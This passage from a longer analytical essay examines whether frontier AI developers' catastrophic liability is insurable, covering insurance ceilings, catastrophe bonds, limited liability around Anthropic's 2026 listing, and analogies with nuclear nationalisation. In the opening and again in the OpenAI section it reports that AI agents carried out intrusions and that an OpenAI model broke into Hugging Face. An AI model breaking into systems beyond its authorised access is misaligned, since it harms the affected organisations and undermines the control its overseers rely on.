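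Filing an exclusion with a state regulator gives an insurer the option to use it. AIG has said it has no current plans to do so, and Bloomberg Law described the rollout as limited. The number of filings therefore overstates how much cover has disappeared, though it shows that insurers want to be able to withdraw cover quickly. The 2026 intrusions by AI agents may encourage them to withdraw it. On 10 July the company that drafts the standard wording confirmed it was working on exclusions for agents, eleven days before OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

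Some losses could go uninsured even when a business has both cyber and general liability insurance. Cyber insurance usually excludes bodily injury and physical damage, as Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic* explains. A general liability policy would normally cover those, but not if it contains a broad AI exclusion. A patient injured by a faulty AI system might then have a valid claim against a clinic that no longer has insurance to cover it.

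A small specialist market has begun to fill such gaps. Armilla AI sells policies of up to $25 million, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company up to $50 million per customer. Jaymin Kim of the broker Marsh doubts that AI needs a separate market, because she sees it as a technology that causes familiar kinds of harm and thinks that separating those losses could complicate how policies work. Her point is reasonable for a chatbot that defames someone, but it does not help with a catastrophe, which ordinary policies excluded before insurers wrote any AI exclusions. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure.

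### Where the $20 billion ceiling comes from

The best-known estimate is Trout's, which puts the most that commercial insurers could cover for a single company at about $20 billion. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund his research but has an interest in showing that AI insurance can work.

Trout looked for the largest cover that companies in any industry already have, rather than calculating how much insurers could afford to lose on AI. The biggest single policies for property damage and liability, such as those for airlines and nuclear operators, appear to be in the low billions of dollars. Some companies hold several such policies, and Trout judges that their combined cover certainly does not exceed $20 billion.

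Trout compares a $20 billion loss with the resources of American property and casualty insurers. Their surplus, the amount by which their assets exceed what they expect to owe, is about $1.1 trillion, so the loss would consume less than 2% of it. But the same surplus also backs all their other policies. Trout estimates that insurers provide $30 trillion to $45 trillion of cover in total, by dividing annual premiums of about $0.9 trillion by an assumed average price of 2% to 3% of the amount covered. Insurers can promise far more than they own because they do not expect all their customers to claim at once.

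The $20 billion figure could be too low, because insurers might have sold more cover to companies that already had as much as they wanted. For AI, the figure is more likely to be too high. Airlines and reactors have long safety records that AI lacks, and a company with several policies may have bought them for different dangers, in which case no single accident would draw on them all.

From his conversations with insurers, Trout thinks a few major ones might now offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for catastrophic AI risk, at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, but that cover would probably be unavailable much beyond $500 million. The ceiling is forty times that amount because it reflects what insurers might provide if AI became as familiar to them as aviation. The $300 million that OpenAI reportedly obtained is a better guide to what they will cover today.

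### Who would pay for losses of $1 billion, $20 billion and $500 billion

Large companies buy insurance in layers. The company pays the first part of a loss itself, one insurer pays the next part up to its limit, and other insurers pay successive layers above that. Once the cover runs out, the company pays again from its own assets.

The table uses a hypothetical developer with $130 billion in cash and no other assets, close to the $131 billion that thezvi reports for Anthropic. The developer pays the first $100 million of any loss and has managed to buy the full $20 billion of cover above it. The losses, in billions of dollars, are sums that courts have ordered it to pay, and all its policies cover them.

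| Who pays | Loss of $1bn | Loss of $20bn | Loss of $500bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, first $0.1bn | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Insurers, next $20bn | 0.9 | 19.9 | 20 |
| Developer, remaining $129.9bn | 0 | 0 | 129.9 |
| Nobody (the liability gap) | 0 | 0 | 350 |

With only $300 million of cover, the victims of the two smaller accidents would still receive full compensation, because the developer could pay the remaining $700 million of the $1 billion loss or $19.7 billion of the $20 billion loss from its own cash. In the largest accident, the liability gap would grow from $350 billion to $369.7 billion, so raising the cover from $300 million to $20 billion would close only about 5% of the gap.

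The larger policy helps victims much more when the developer is poor. If the developer had $5 billion instead of $130 billion, a $20 billion loss would leave victims $14.7 billion short under the smaller policy, while the larger one would allow them to be fully compensated. In 2025 Trout found it very plausible that a $20 billion liability would bankrupt many AI startups, though he thought Anthropic might be able to raise the money. Anthropic's cash has since made that danger much smaller for Anthropic. However, not all of this cash would be available to victims, because thezvi also reports that the company has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, and other creditors might compete for what is left.

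Adding more insurers to the top of the programme would not be enough to cover the $500 billion loss, because it would use up nearly half the combined surplus of all American property and casualty insurers. They need that money to pay claims from hurricanes, fires and car crashes.

### Whether insurance makes developers safer

Insurance could make AI companies safer even where it covers little of the loss. An insurer that stands to lose $2 billion has a reason to inspect the company, charge more for dangerous practices and refuse cover until those practices change. Supporters call this regulation by insurance. But insurance also creates moral hazard, since a company may take less care when an insurer bears part of its losses, and there is dispute over which effect is stronger.

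Nuclear power is one of the better examples for supporters. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants regularly and charges more to insure those it rates as riskier. Trout found that its ratings correlate with the government regulator's reports. In other fields, fire insurers founded the association that still writes many American fire codes, and cyber insurers have required customers to protect their accounts with more than a password. In one study, American drivers who let insurers monitor them in exchange for a possible discount were already safer than average, and became 30% safer still.

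Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are much more pessimistic. In a 2025 study of cyber insurance described by CSIS, they found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked shallow questions and enforced their requirements inconsistently. Insurers may even have helped finance criminals by reimbursing ransom payments. Trout disagrees with Schwarcz and Wolff about AI, but also cites their finding that insurers help companies reduce their liability by hiring lawyers who keep damaging information hidden. Such conduct reduces what the insurer pays but leaves the danger unchanged or increases it.

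Evidence on whether insurance reduces harm is mixed because insurers behave differently with different risks. In the pollution studies Trout reviews, insurance against small, frequent spills was sometimes associated with more pollution, and at best reduced it slightly. Insurance against catastrophic spills and leaking storage tanks appears to have reduced harm. Trout suggests that insurers take more care when one accident could cost them a great deal, because learning about the risk from claims would be too expensive.

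Moral hazard is also less of a problem for the largest accidents. In the $500 billion example, the developer loses everything with or without insurance, so the policy gives it no reason to be less careful. In the $20 billion example, insurance reduces the developer's loss from $20 billion to $100 million, which weakens its incentive to be careful. Insurers most need to offset this effect for accidents of this size.

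Trout expects a benefit only under fairly demanding conditions. Each developer would need around $2 billion or more of cover for the catastrophes that insurers now exclude. The cover would have to concentrate on the few companies at the frontier, because insurers put more effort into a handful of large customers than into thousands of small ones. The insurer should be a specialist, preferably a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. Developers could not use captives, which are insurers they own themselves, because a captive would have little reason to challenge its owner. Clear and strict liability would also help, because an insurer that cannot avoid paying by disputing fault has more reason to prevent the accident.

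These conditions will not arise without a law that makes insurance compulsory. Because $2 billion of cover is four times the level at which Trout expects supply to fail, developers would have to create a mutual insurer or the government would have to push insurers into a joint pool. He thinks a law requiring many companies to carry about $100 million of cover, while allowing captive insurers and exclusions, would achieve almost nothing.

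A mutual owned by frontier developers seems better suited to inspecting its members than to spreading their losses. It would have only a few members, all building similar systems by similar methods, so it would lack the many independent exposures needed to spread losses. An accident at one developer could also drive away the others' customers just when those developers had to help pay for it. Trout argues that the members would watch each other closely for this reason. But they are also fierce competitors, and might not want to show a rival's engineers how their models work.

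The size of the premium is unlikely to change a rich developer's behaviour. Trout suspects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash against a major accident. A yearly premium of 10% on $2 billion of cover is only $200 million. The insurer's power to refuse cover could change a developer's behaviour where insurance is compulsory, as in Weil's proposal. The usefulness of that power depends on whether the insurer's engineers can recognise a dangerous model. Trout admits that insurers would struggle to price the risks of individual companies, but points out that a government agency would too, because most of the expertise is inside the developers.

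### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond covers losses from a disaster with money from investors instead of insurers. Suppose a developer wants $1 billion of cover for three years. A separate company sells $1 billion of bonds and puts the proceeds into safe government debt. The developer pays that company $100 million a year, which it passes on to the investors along with the interest on the government debt. If no catastrophe occurs, the investors get their $1 billion back after three years, having earned an extra $300 million. If one does occur, the investors lose their $1 billion, which goes towards the developer's liabilities.

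Insurers already use catastrophe bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes, and Trout cites a report that Google's parent company, Alphabet, turned to them for earthquake insurance. For AI, their main advantage would be access to pension funds and other large investors, which together hold far more than the insurance industry's surplus. The money is also set aside from the start, so victims' compensation would not depend on an insurer surviving the disaster. Each investor knows the most it can lose, and a fund with 0.1% of its assets in AI bonds could lose all of that without much difficulty.

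The contract must specify which event makes the investors lose their money, and this is much harder for AI than for an earthquake, whose magnitude scientists measure within hours. A bond that pays when courts hold the developer liable could tie up the investors' money for years of litigation. A bond that pays when an AI system causes a certain number of deaths would pay sooner, but someone would still have to decide whether AI caused the deaths. The World Bank's pandemic bonds, sold in 2017, show the danger of a badly chosen trigger. Their conditions included a waiting period and a minimum number of deaths in more than one country, and they released no money for Covid-19 until April 2020, when the disease had already spread around the world.

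Investors would also have to estimate the probability of the event. At a 3% annual chance of losing everything, the bonds in the example have an expected loss of about $30 million a year, so the $100 million payment is attractive. At 15%, the expected loss is about $150 million and no sensible investor would buy. Investors in hurricane bonds rely on more than a century of weather records, but nobody has a comparable basis for choosing between 3% and 15% for AI. A developer also has far more control over its accidents than a homeowner has over the weather, so bond investors would face the same moral hazard as an insurer and would probably need someone to inspect the developer for them.

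Investors like existing catastrophe bonds partly because an earthquake rarely drags down the stock market. An AI catastrophe could well do so, especially if investors had put a large share of their savings into AI companies. They would then lose money on the bonds while their other holdings were falling, so they would want a higher return. The market is also small compared with the potential losses, with tens of billions of dollars of bonds outstanding for all types of disaster. If investors bought $20 billion of AI bonds from the developer in the $500 billion example, the liability gap would fall from $350 billion to $330 billion.

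## Whether stock markets can finance a developer with uninsurable liability

Stock markets can finance a frontier developer whose worst losses nobody will insure. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, just over three weeks after warning that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe, and investors wanted far more shares than it was selling. This is strong evidence against the refusal argument, in which the size of the liability frightens investors away. It doesn't address the cost-shifting argument, in which other people carry most of the risk.

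### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic planned to charge between $70 and $78 a share in its IPO but charged $83. Investors had ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX’s record debut*. That figure probably exaggerates demand, since investors who expect to receive only part of an order have reason to ask for more than they want. But Anthropic sold its shares above the planned price even after increasing the offering from 825 million shares to 980 million.

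When the sale closed on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) reported proceeds of $93.5 billion, with $91.6 billion going to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. First-day reports gave $81.3 billion because they left out an additional 147 million shares that the banks had an option to buy. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought a further $26 billion of non-voting shares in a private placement, a sale to chosen investors outside the public offering. Some of them also supply Anthropic with chips or computing power, so they had commercial reasons to invest that a pension fund lacks. The public offering, which was the largest on record even without their money, is therefore the better test of whether stock markets can finance a developer with uninsurable liability.

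According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic's IPO price of $83 a share valued it at about $1.1 trillion counting only existing shares, or $1.5 trillion fully diluted, which includes shares it may still have to issue, for example to employees. The shares opened at $111.50, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. They closed at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026).

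CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reported that the price then fell below $83 on 24 November, touched $73.85 the next day and climbed to a record $122.18 on 3 December. On 4 December it closed at $126, 52% above the offer price. The German article *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026) attributed that day's rise to figures showing that Anthropic's quarterly revenue had overtaken OpenAI's. The insurance warning did not change as the price rose from $73.85 to $126, so these swings probably reveal little about how investors judge the risk of a catastrophe.

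Lenders were more cautious than shareholders. Thezvi noted that Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade. That rating implies a real chance that lenders will lose money, but it would be unsurprising even if the company's models were harmless, because Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing.

Anthropic's listing shows that a company with uninsurable catastrophic liability can get as far as filing to go public, which Karp doubted. One listing does not prove that investors will always be willing to fund such a company. Anthropic has never caused a catastrophe, and investors might stop funding developers after a serious accident at any of them. The roughly $118 billion Anthropic raised from the offering and the private placement also covers only about 13% of its commitments, so most of the rest will have to come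 from customers or further fundraising.

### OpenAI's decision to wait

OpenAI has not listed on the stock market, and Karp reportedly thought it never would. However, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had ruled out a 2026 listing before Karp spoke. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 12 September 2026) quoted him as saying that safety concerns made this "an ill-advised moment to go public". Altman wanted time to work out what safety would require and how companies and governments could cooperate. He also said OpenAI had to be free to put its mission first, even where this was "not obviously in the interest of our business". At the end of September he repeated that the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (Marketplace, 2026).

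None of these reasons concerns insurance or the size of a possible court judgment. There were also commercial reasons to wait. Ma recalls that the New York Times reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards a delay, and that a top consideration was SpaceX's listing, after which SpaceX's shares jumped and then quickly tumbled. Xataka's *OpenAI ya había presentado los papeles para salir a bolsa* points out that a listed company must publish its losses, commitments and risks every quarter, and that OpenAI expects to burn through $665 billion by 2030. Xataka does not conclude that safety is a pretext, and Altman made a similar argument in 2023, when he said that superintelligence would require decisions the market would find very strange.

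OpenAI can wait because private investors still fund it. They include technology companies, sovereign wealth funds and mutual funds, and they valued OpenAI at $852 billion early in the year. Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026) reported that OpenAI raised another $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. One of its models broke into Hugging Face between those two valuations. Limited liability protects private shareholders as well as public ones, so private investors' willingness to pay more after the breach also counts against the refusal argument.

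Private money may not last indefinitely. OpenAI lost $39 billion in 2025, and the venture capitalist Sarah Kunst told Marketplace that the stock market has more money than all the wealthy people looking for private investments. If OpenAI tried to list in 2027 and investors refused to buy its shares because they feared lawsuits, Karp's prediction would look much more plausible.

### Why a shareholder can disregard the largest losses

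Suppose again that a company is worth $1 trillion and has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm, but that its victims could collect everything it is worth instead of only $100 billion. The expected harm is $100 billion a year, of which shareholders bear $10 billion and other people bear $90 billion.

If shareholders face a 1% annual chance of losing everything, someone with $10,000 in the company has an expected loss of $100 a year, which is small compared with the ordinary risks of owning shares. An investor who bought Anthropic at its first-day high of $115.10 had a paper loss of 36% when the price reached its low six days later. An investor who otherwise expects the shares to return 10% a year on average would expect about 9% after accounting for the 1% risk, and may still want to buy.

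In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) modelled a party that owns too little to pay for the harm it can cause. The party decides how much to spend on preventing an accident by comparing the cost of care with the reduction in what it expects to pay. Because it cannot pay more than it owns, it spends too little on prevention.

Suppose the $1 trillion company could halve the chance of the accident, from 1% to 0.5%, with a testing programme that costs $20 billion a year. This would prevent $50 billion of expected harm, so the programme is worthwhile for society. But it would reduce the shareholders' expected loss by only $5 billion, so a company that cared only about them would refuse. Under a negligence rule, the company would not be liable for an accident if it had run the programme. If it could also survive the accident, the programme would save shareholders their full $10 billion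 expected loss. The company would then pay for a programme costing $8 billion, but not one costing $20 billion.

Limited liability therefore subsidises risk at the expense of potential victims instead of taxpayers. In the example, the subsidy is worth $90 billion a year, while Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. Nobody knows whether 1% is a realistic probability, but a company of Anthropic's present size could not pay for the risk in the example.

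Defenders of limited liability could answer that AI developers also create benefits they cannot charge for, such as a cure that arrives sooner, and that a subsidy may compensate them for this. That is a reasonable argument for subsidising AI research, but a poor one for doing so through limited liability. If two developers produce the same benefits, limited liability gives more help to the one that puts more people at risk.

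The worst outcomes affect an investor's choices even less. thezvi remarked that Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically if AI kills everyone. Every other investment would perform the same way, so avoiding Anthropic offers no financial protection against extinction.

A catastrophe that damaged the economy without destroying it could hurt an investor's other holdings, so a fund that owns shares in most large companies has a financial reason to want safer AI. But refusing to buy Anthropic's shares would do little if other investors bought them. Anthropic's public shareholders also cannot outvote its founders, who hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust elects four of the company's seven directors.

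### How far a rich company can insure itself

A developer with enough cash can pay for an accident itself. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September, and the $118 billion from the offering and the private placement would bring that to about $250 billion before fees and later spending. Trout estimated that commercial insurers could cover at most $20 billion for one company, and Anthropic would have more than twelve times that amount. If it still had the money after an accident, it could fully compensate the victims of a $100 billion disaster.

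Anthropic told investors that it would use the proceeds of its IPO for general corporate purposes, including computing, infrastructure and staff, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. It did not raise the money to compensate victims, and about $70 billion of its commitments fall due within a year. Unless a law or contract requires a reserve, a company can spend its cash before anyone makes a claim. It can also borrow against particular assets, which reduces what victims collect because secured lenders are generally paid first from those assets in bankruptcy.

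A government could require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets or buy insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that such rules can make companies more careful but may also shut out companies that ought to be allowed to operate. Anthropic could afford to keep $100 billion in reserve today, but requiring this of every frontier developer would exclude almost any newcomer, however safe its methods. Compulsory insurance would let smaller companies take part, but Shavell found that it improves their incentives only if insurers can observe how careful they are, which is difficult with AI.

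Even if Anthropic is worth $1.1 trillion, it might not be able to raise a few hundred billion dollars for the victims of an accident by selling new shares. Most of that value is investors' estimate of future profits, which the accident could destroy. Customers might leave, a government might order the company to withdraw its models, and its engineers might look for other jobs. New investors would also know that their money was going to the victims instead of into the business.

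Anthropic has about 13 billion shares. To raise $300 billion at $83 each, it would have to sell 3.6 billion new ones. If the price had fallen by 90%, to $8.30, it would have to sell 36 billion, almost three times its current number. Long before that, investors would probably conclude that the company could never pay its debts and refuse to buy at any price. A developer's wealth is therefore a good source of compensation for accidents that leave the business intact but a very poor one for a catastrophe.

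### Making shareholders pay the rest

In 1991 the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* that if a company cannot pay the people it has injured, its shareholders should pay the rest in proportion to their holdings. A shareholder with 1% of the company would owe 1% of the shortfall, even if other shareholders failed to pay theirs. The rule would apply only to torts. Hansmann and Kraakman saw less need to protect banks and suppliers, who, unlike most accident victims, can negotiate with a company before dealing with it.

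The table applies this rule to the $1 trillion company, assuming it has $250 billion in cash and loses the rest of its value after the accident. It shows expected losses in billions of dollars a year.

| Rule | Shareholders | Victims |
|---|---|---|
| Limited liability, if victims could collect the full market value | 10 | 90 |
| Limited liability, if victims collect only the cash | 10 | 97.5 |
| Unlimited liability, if every shareholder pays | 107.5 | 0 |

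The losses in the last two rows add up to more than $100 billion because the accident destroys $750 billion of the company's value as well as causing $10 trillion of harm. Under unlimited liability, someone with $10,000 in the company would lose that money in an accident and owe another $97,500. Her expected loss would be $1,075 a year, nearly 11% of her investment, and she would probably sell unless the company became much safer. The $20 billion testing programme would now save shareholders more than $50 billion a year, so they would want it. The refusal argument would also be right under unlimited liability, because investors would have to worry about the size of a catastrophe.

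Critics replied that the rule would be hard to enforce. Janet Cooper Alexander argued in *Unlimited Shareholder Liability Through a Procedural Lens* that state courts would often lack jurisdiction over shareholders with no other connection to the state. A federal statute could solve much of that problem for shareholders in the United States, but not for those abroad. Joseph Grundfest predicted in *The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability* that investors whom claimants could not reach would buy the shares of dangerous companies, and that other investors would find ways to share in the profits without owning the shares. Hansmann and Kraakman disputed that evasion would be so easy.

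An older defence of limited liability is that it lets people invest in many companies without investigating each one. Proportional liability weakens that argument, since a small shareholder's bill would not depend on how rich the other shareholders were. California applied such a rule to company debts until 1931, and companies there still found investors, though none of them could have left its shareholders owing trillions of dollars.

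For frontier AI, the rule looks most useful for losses in the hundreds of billions. Amazon and Google together own 28.4% of Anthropic, so they would owe $28.4 billion of a $100 billion shortfall and could probably pay. They would owe about $2.8 trillion of a $9.75 trillion shortfall, and millions of smaller shareholders would also face bills many times larger than their investments. Many could not pay, and selling their other assets might spread the damage to companies unconnected to AI. The rule would also provide no compensation after extinction. It could still make developers safer in advance, because even the prospect of losing ten times their investment would give shareholders a reason to demand precautions.

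### Whether listings should wait for regulation

In October 2026, before Anthropic published its prospectus, Common Dreams ran an essay calling for the listing to be postponed. Its author describes limited liability as a privilege the state grants on the understanding that insurance, regulation or some other form of compensation will deal with the harm a company causes. The author concludes that the government must control the danger of an existential catastrophe in advance, because no one can pay for it afterwards in the way that chemical companies can pay for an explosion.

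The essay asks the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to withhold its clearance until Anthropic discloses what insurance it has, who would bear the cost of a catastrophe, and whether it could pause for safety without breaking its computing contracts. It also asks Congress to temporarily ban listings by frontier developers, then pass a law requiring a federal licence. Licensed companies would need independent tests before deployment, and insurance and compensation funds in proportion to the harm they could plausibly cause. The government could order a pause regardless of their contracts, and executives who carelessly certified a model as safe would be personally liable. The author expects a delay of a few months and wants the same licensing rules for companies that are already listed, such as Alphabet and Microsoft.

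The essay's reason for stopping the listing, as opposed to the technology, is that once pension funds and index funds hold the shares, millions of savers stand to lose money from any law that slows AI development. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for individual investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026). It was also due to join the Russell 1000 after trading on 11 December, which would require funds that copy the index to buy its shares (finanzen.at, *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy Before Its Dec. 15 Share Unlock?*, 2026). The essay is probably right that wider ownership makes strict regulation harder to pass, although Amazon's and Google's shareholders already had a large indirect stake in Anthropic.

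The best argument for a listing is that it forces a company to reveal things it could otherwise keep private. Anthropic's prospectus let outsiders examine its computing commitments, its unusual voting structure and its uncapped promises to customers. thezvi concluded from it that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. The public knows much less about OpenAI and learns about its finances mainly through leaks. Investors, journalists and regulators can also compare a listed company's later reports with its prospectus, and shareholders can sue if the company misleads them about a danger.

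This reply supports disclosure more than it supports the listing, because Congress could require private developers to publish the same information. Disclosure also mainly serves people deciding whether to buy shares. The prospectus carries the standard notice that the SEC has neither approved nor disapproved the securities, and the essay acknowledges that the SEC cannot block an offering because the business is dangerous. Thezvi thought Anthropic had downplayed the danger "quite a lot", even though the prospectus has more than 90 pages of risks. A perfectly candid prospectus would still leave the victims' expected loss at $97.5 billion, because investors who learn that strangers bear most of the risk have no financial reason to stay away.

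Postponing the listing would not have removed the subsidy either, because private shareholders also have limited liability and Anthropic already had $131.8 billion to continue its work. The licence the essay proposes would do much more than its proposed moratorium, because a licence could require the $20 billion testing programme that shareholders would refuse to fund. The strongest argument for the moratorium is that it might have made a licensing law easier to pass. The SEC declared Anthropic's registration effective on 18 November, and trading began the next day.

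### What survives of the argument

The refusal argument fails on the present evidence. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI needs government money, because limited liability will continue to protect their investors however large the possible harm becomes. The third premise could still become true after a serious accident, or if legislatures adopted something like Hansmann and Kraakman's rule, but it gives no reason to nationalise now.

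The cost-shifting argument still holds, and Anthropic's success makes it more pressing because more money now funds a risk that shareholders mostly do not bear. It is also the most plausible economic reason for public ownership. If the US government owned the $1 trillion company, American taxpayers would bear the $10 billion expected loss as its owners, and many of them would also bear part of the $97.5 billion as potential victims. A government that counted both losses would pay for the testing programme, at least if enough of the potential victims were American. But the government could also require a private company to run the programme, without spending $1 trillion to buy the company.

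## The comparison with nuclear weapons

The American government owns the country's nuclear weapons because Congress wanted to control who could have a bomb. Congress did not give liability as a reason, so the history only weakly supports the fourth premise, that the state can bear the developers' liability as it does for nuclear weapons. It better supports a separate argument, that AI is too dangerous to leave in private hands regardless of who pays for the damage.

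### The argument from weapons of mass destruction

In *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, makes the strongest version of the separate argument. He argues that no private company may build, own or sell a nuclear weapon, so none should own advanced AI, which its builders warn could do comparable harm. He cites a recent essay in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the most powerful systems may soon resemble weaponisable nuclear material more than cars and aeroplanes, which inspections and engineering standards keep reasonably safe.

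The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and objects to a handful of "oligarchs" controlling it. Many readers thought he was proposing a bailout, but he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing, because the question is one of sovereignty and "the people must win". Karp also talks about nationalisation, but he imagined the companies asking the state to rescue them from their debts.

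Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted in a 2024 memo that by 2026 or 2027 the Pentagon and Congress would be asking whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He thought the government would go ahead, probably through a relationship like the one it has with Lockheed Martin, a private arms manufacturer, rather than by buying the companies outright. In March 2026 Sam Altman said it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", but added that he did not know and that it did not seem very likely on the current trajectory, according to Futurism. Neither man recommended that the state buy a company that already has shareholders and millions of customers.

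The scale of the possible harm does not settle who should own a technology. Private companies own chemical plants that could kill thousands of people, and the law imposes safety rules on them. Leicht observes in *Locked Down* that states have kept their monopoly on violence by absorbing powerful technologies such as tanks and missiles. But private companies build many of those tanks and missiles, so a state can control the use of a weapon without owning its manufacturer. Daalder therefore has to show that AI resembles the bomb in the respects that led Congress to choose government ownership.

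State ownership might also concentrate power over AI further. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the heads of AI companies, who decide when to release a model, with the American president, who can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement. She finds the nuclear analogy useful as a warning against giving one person so much responsibility. Nationalisation could hand the decisions of several chief executives to a single president, unless Congress required other people to approve them. Ackerman could answer that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive such as Altman.

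Some supporters of public ownership argue without the nuclear comparison. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) appeal to America's record of fostering space and telecommunications technology for the public good. Their proposal depends on markets rejecting the companies, but investors bought Anthropic's shares eagerly when it listed. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), replies to such proposals that every major technology prompts calls for central control.

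### What Congress put under state ownership in 1946

The U.S. government already owned the bomb when Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The army's Manhattan Project had developed it during the war with public money, and the act created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission to take over the project's property.

Congress made the Commission the owner of all fissionable material in the country, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, the explosive ingredients of a bomb. The Commission also became the sole owner of every plant that could produce enough of this material for a bomb within a reasonable time. Smaller research facilities and uranium ore could stay private, but owners needed a licence to transfer mined ore.

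Nobody could make or acquire an atomic weapon without authorisation from the Atomic Energy Commission, and the Commission could produce weapons only with the president's consent, renewed at least once a year. Congress also revoked patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons. Anyone who passed on secret data about either with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

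At the start of the 1946 Act, Congress said it wanted atomic energy to raise living standards and strengthen private competition, subject to "the paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security". Its reasons for controlling fissionable material included security and making the fullest use of the new field. The National Academies' *The McMahon Act* also describes the law as focused on safeguards and security for materials.

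Private companies ran many of the state's plants. The government owned the buildings, the material and the product, while a contractor supplied the managers and engineers. During the war, for example, the chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington state for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The 1946 Act let the Commission continue such contracts, provided that the contractor did not subcontract without permission, reported on its work, accepted frequent inspections and obeyed the Commission's safety and security rules.

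Congress nationalised certain materials and factories but left the companies in private ownership. DuPont kept its shareholders and went on selling nylon. A similar AI policy might nationalise one dangerous model and the data centre that runs it, and pay the developer to operate them. The developer would remain private and keep its other products and its debts.

The 1946 Act also does not support Ackerman's plan to pay the owners nothing, because Congress promised "just compensation" to anyone who lost fissionable material or a patent.

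### What the 1954 Act returned to private hands

Under the 1946 rules, a private company could not run a commercial nuclear power station, because uranium reactors produce plutonium and the Commission could not license commercial activities that produced fissionable material. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* allowed private companies to own reactors under licence, but the government kept legal title to the enriched uranium inside them. A 1964 law ended that arrangement, but according to a statutory note reproduced by CustomsMobile, private ownership of the material did not reduce the government's power to regulate it.

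| | Under the 1946 Act | Under the 1954 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic weapons | State control | State control |
| Plants able to make material for a bomb | State, often with private contractors | State, unless licensed |
| Plutonium and enriched uranium | State | State (private ownership allowed from 1964) |
| Commercial power reactors | No private ownership | Private ownership under licence |
| Uranium ore after mining | Private, with a licence to transfer it | Private, with a licence to transfer it |

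State ownership of the production plants lasted longer. The U.S. Code (2010) still makes the government the exclusive owner of all of them except research facilities, licensed plants and those of the United States Enrichment Corporation.

Congress relied less on government ownership of atomic energy and more on licences as civilian uses became practical. AI already has an enormous civilian market, so it more closely resembles atomic energy in 1954 than in 1946. A defender of nationalisation can fairly answer that Congress allowed private reactors but kept weapons in government hands, and that the 1946 law is the right model for any AI system as dangerous as a weapon.

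### Whether liability was a reason for state ownership

Congress did not mention liability to injured people in its 1946 declaration of policy or in the provisions that put plants, material and weapons under state control. It promised "just compensation" there mainly to people whose property the government took. Victims of a nuclear accident would have had to seek compensation under other laws.

Liability did matter to the contractors. DuPont agreed to build Hanford only after the government promised to cover its losses, because nobody could estimate the hazards of making plutonium. This is probably the closest historical parallel to the request Karp imagined, since a private company asked the state for protection from a liability it could not measure. But DuPont received an indemnity and stayed private, and the government owned Hanford because it wanted a bomb, not because of the liability.

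In 1954 Congress protected the federal government from liability for private companies' nuclear accidents by requiring every company licensed to use the government's nuclear material to hold the United States harmless from any resulting damages. Congress did mention damage that might cross state lines, but as a basis for its constitutional power to regulate nuclear facilities. When the reactor owners' liability became a problem, Congress capped it in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and left the reactors privately owned.

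The state has dealt with nuclear liability by indemnifying companies and by capping their liability, and neither required it to buy a company. Its record of compensating people harmed by its own weapons is also less reassuring than the premise suggests, since many people exposed to fallout from weapons tests waited decades for payment.

### How an AI model differs from a bomb

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She defends the comparison despite the many differences between the technologies, because it can supply useful concepts, warn against policies that failed and make radical proposals easier to discuss. But arguing that the state should own AI because it owns nuclear weapons means transferring a policy directly from one technology to the other. Hatz accepts that direct transfers require much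 closer similarity than those other uses do.

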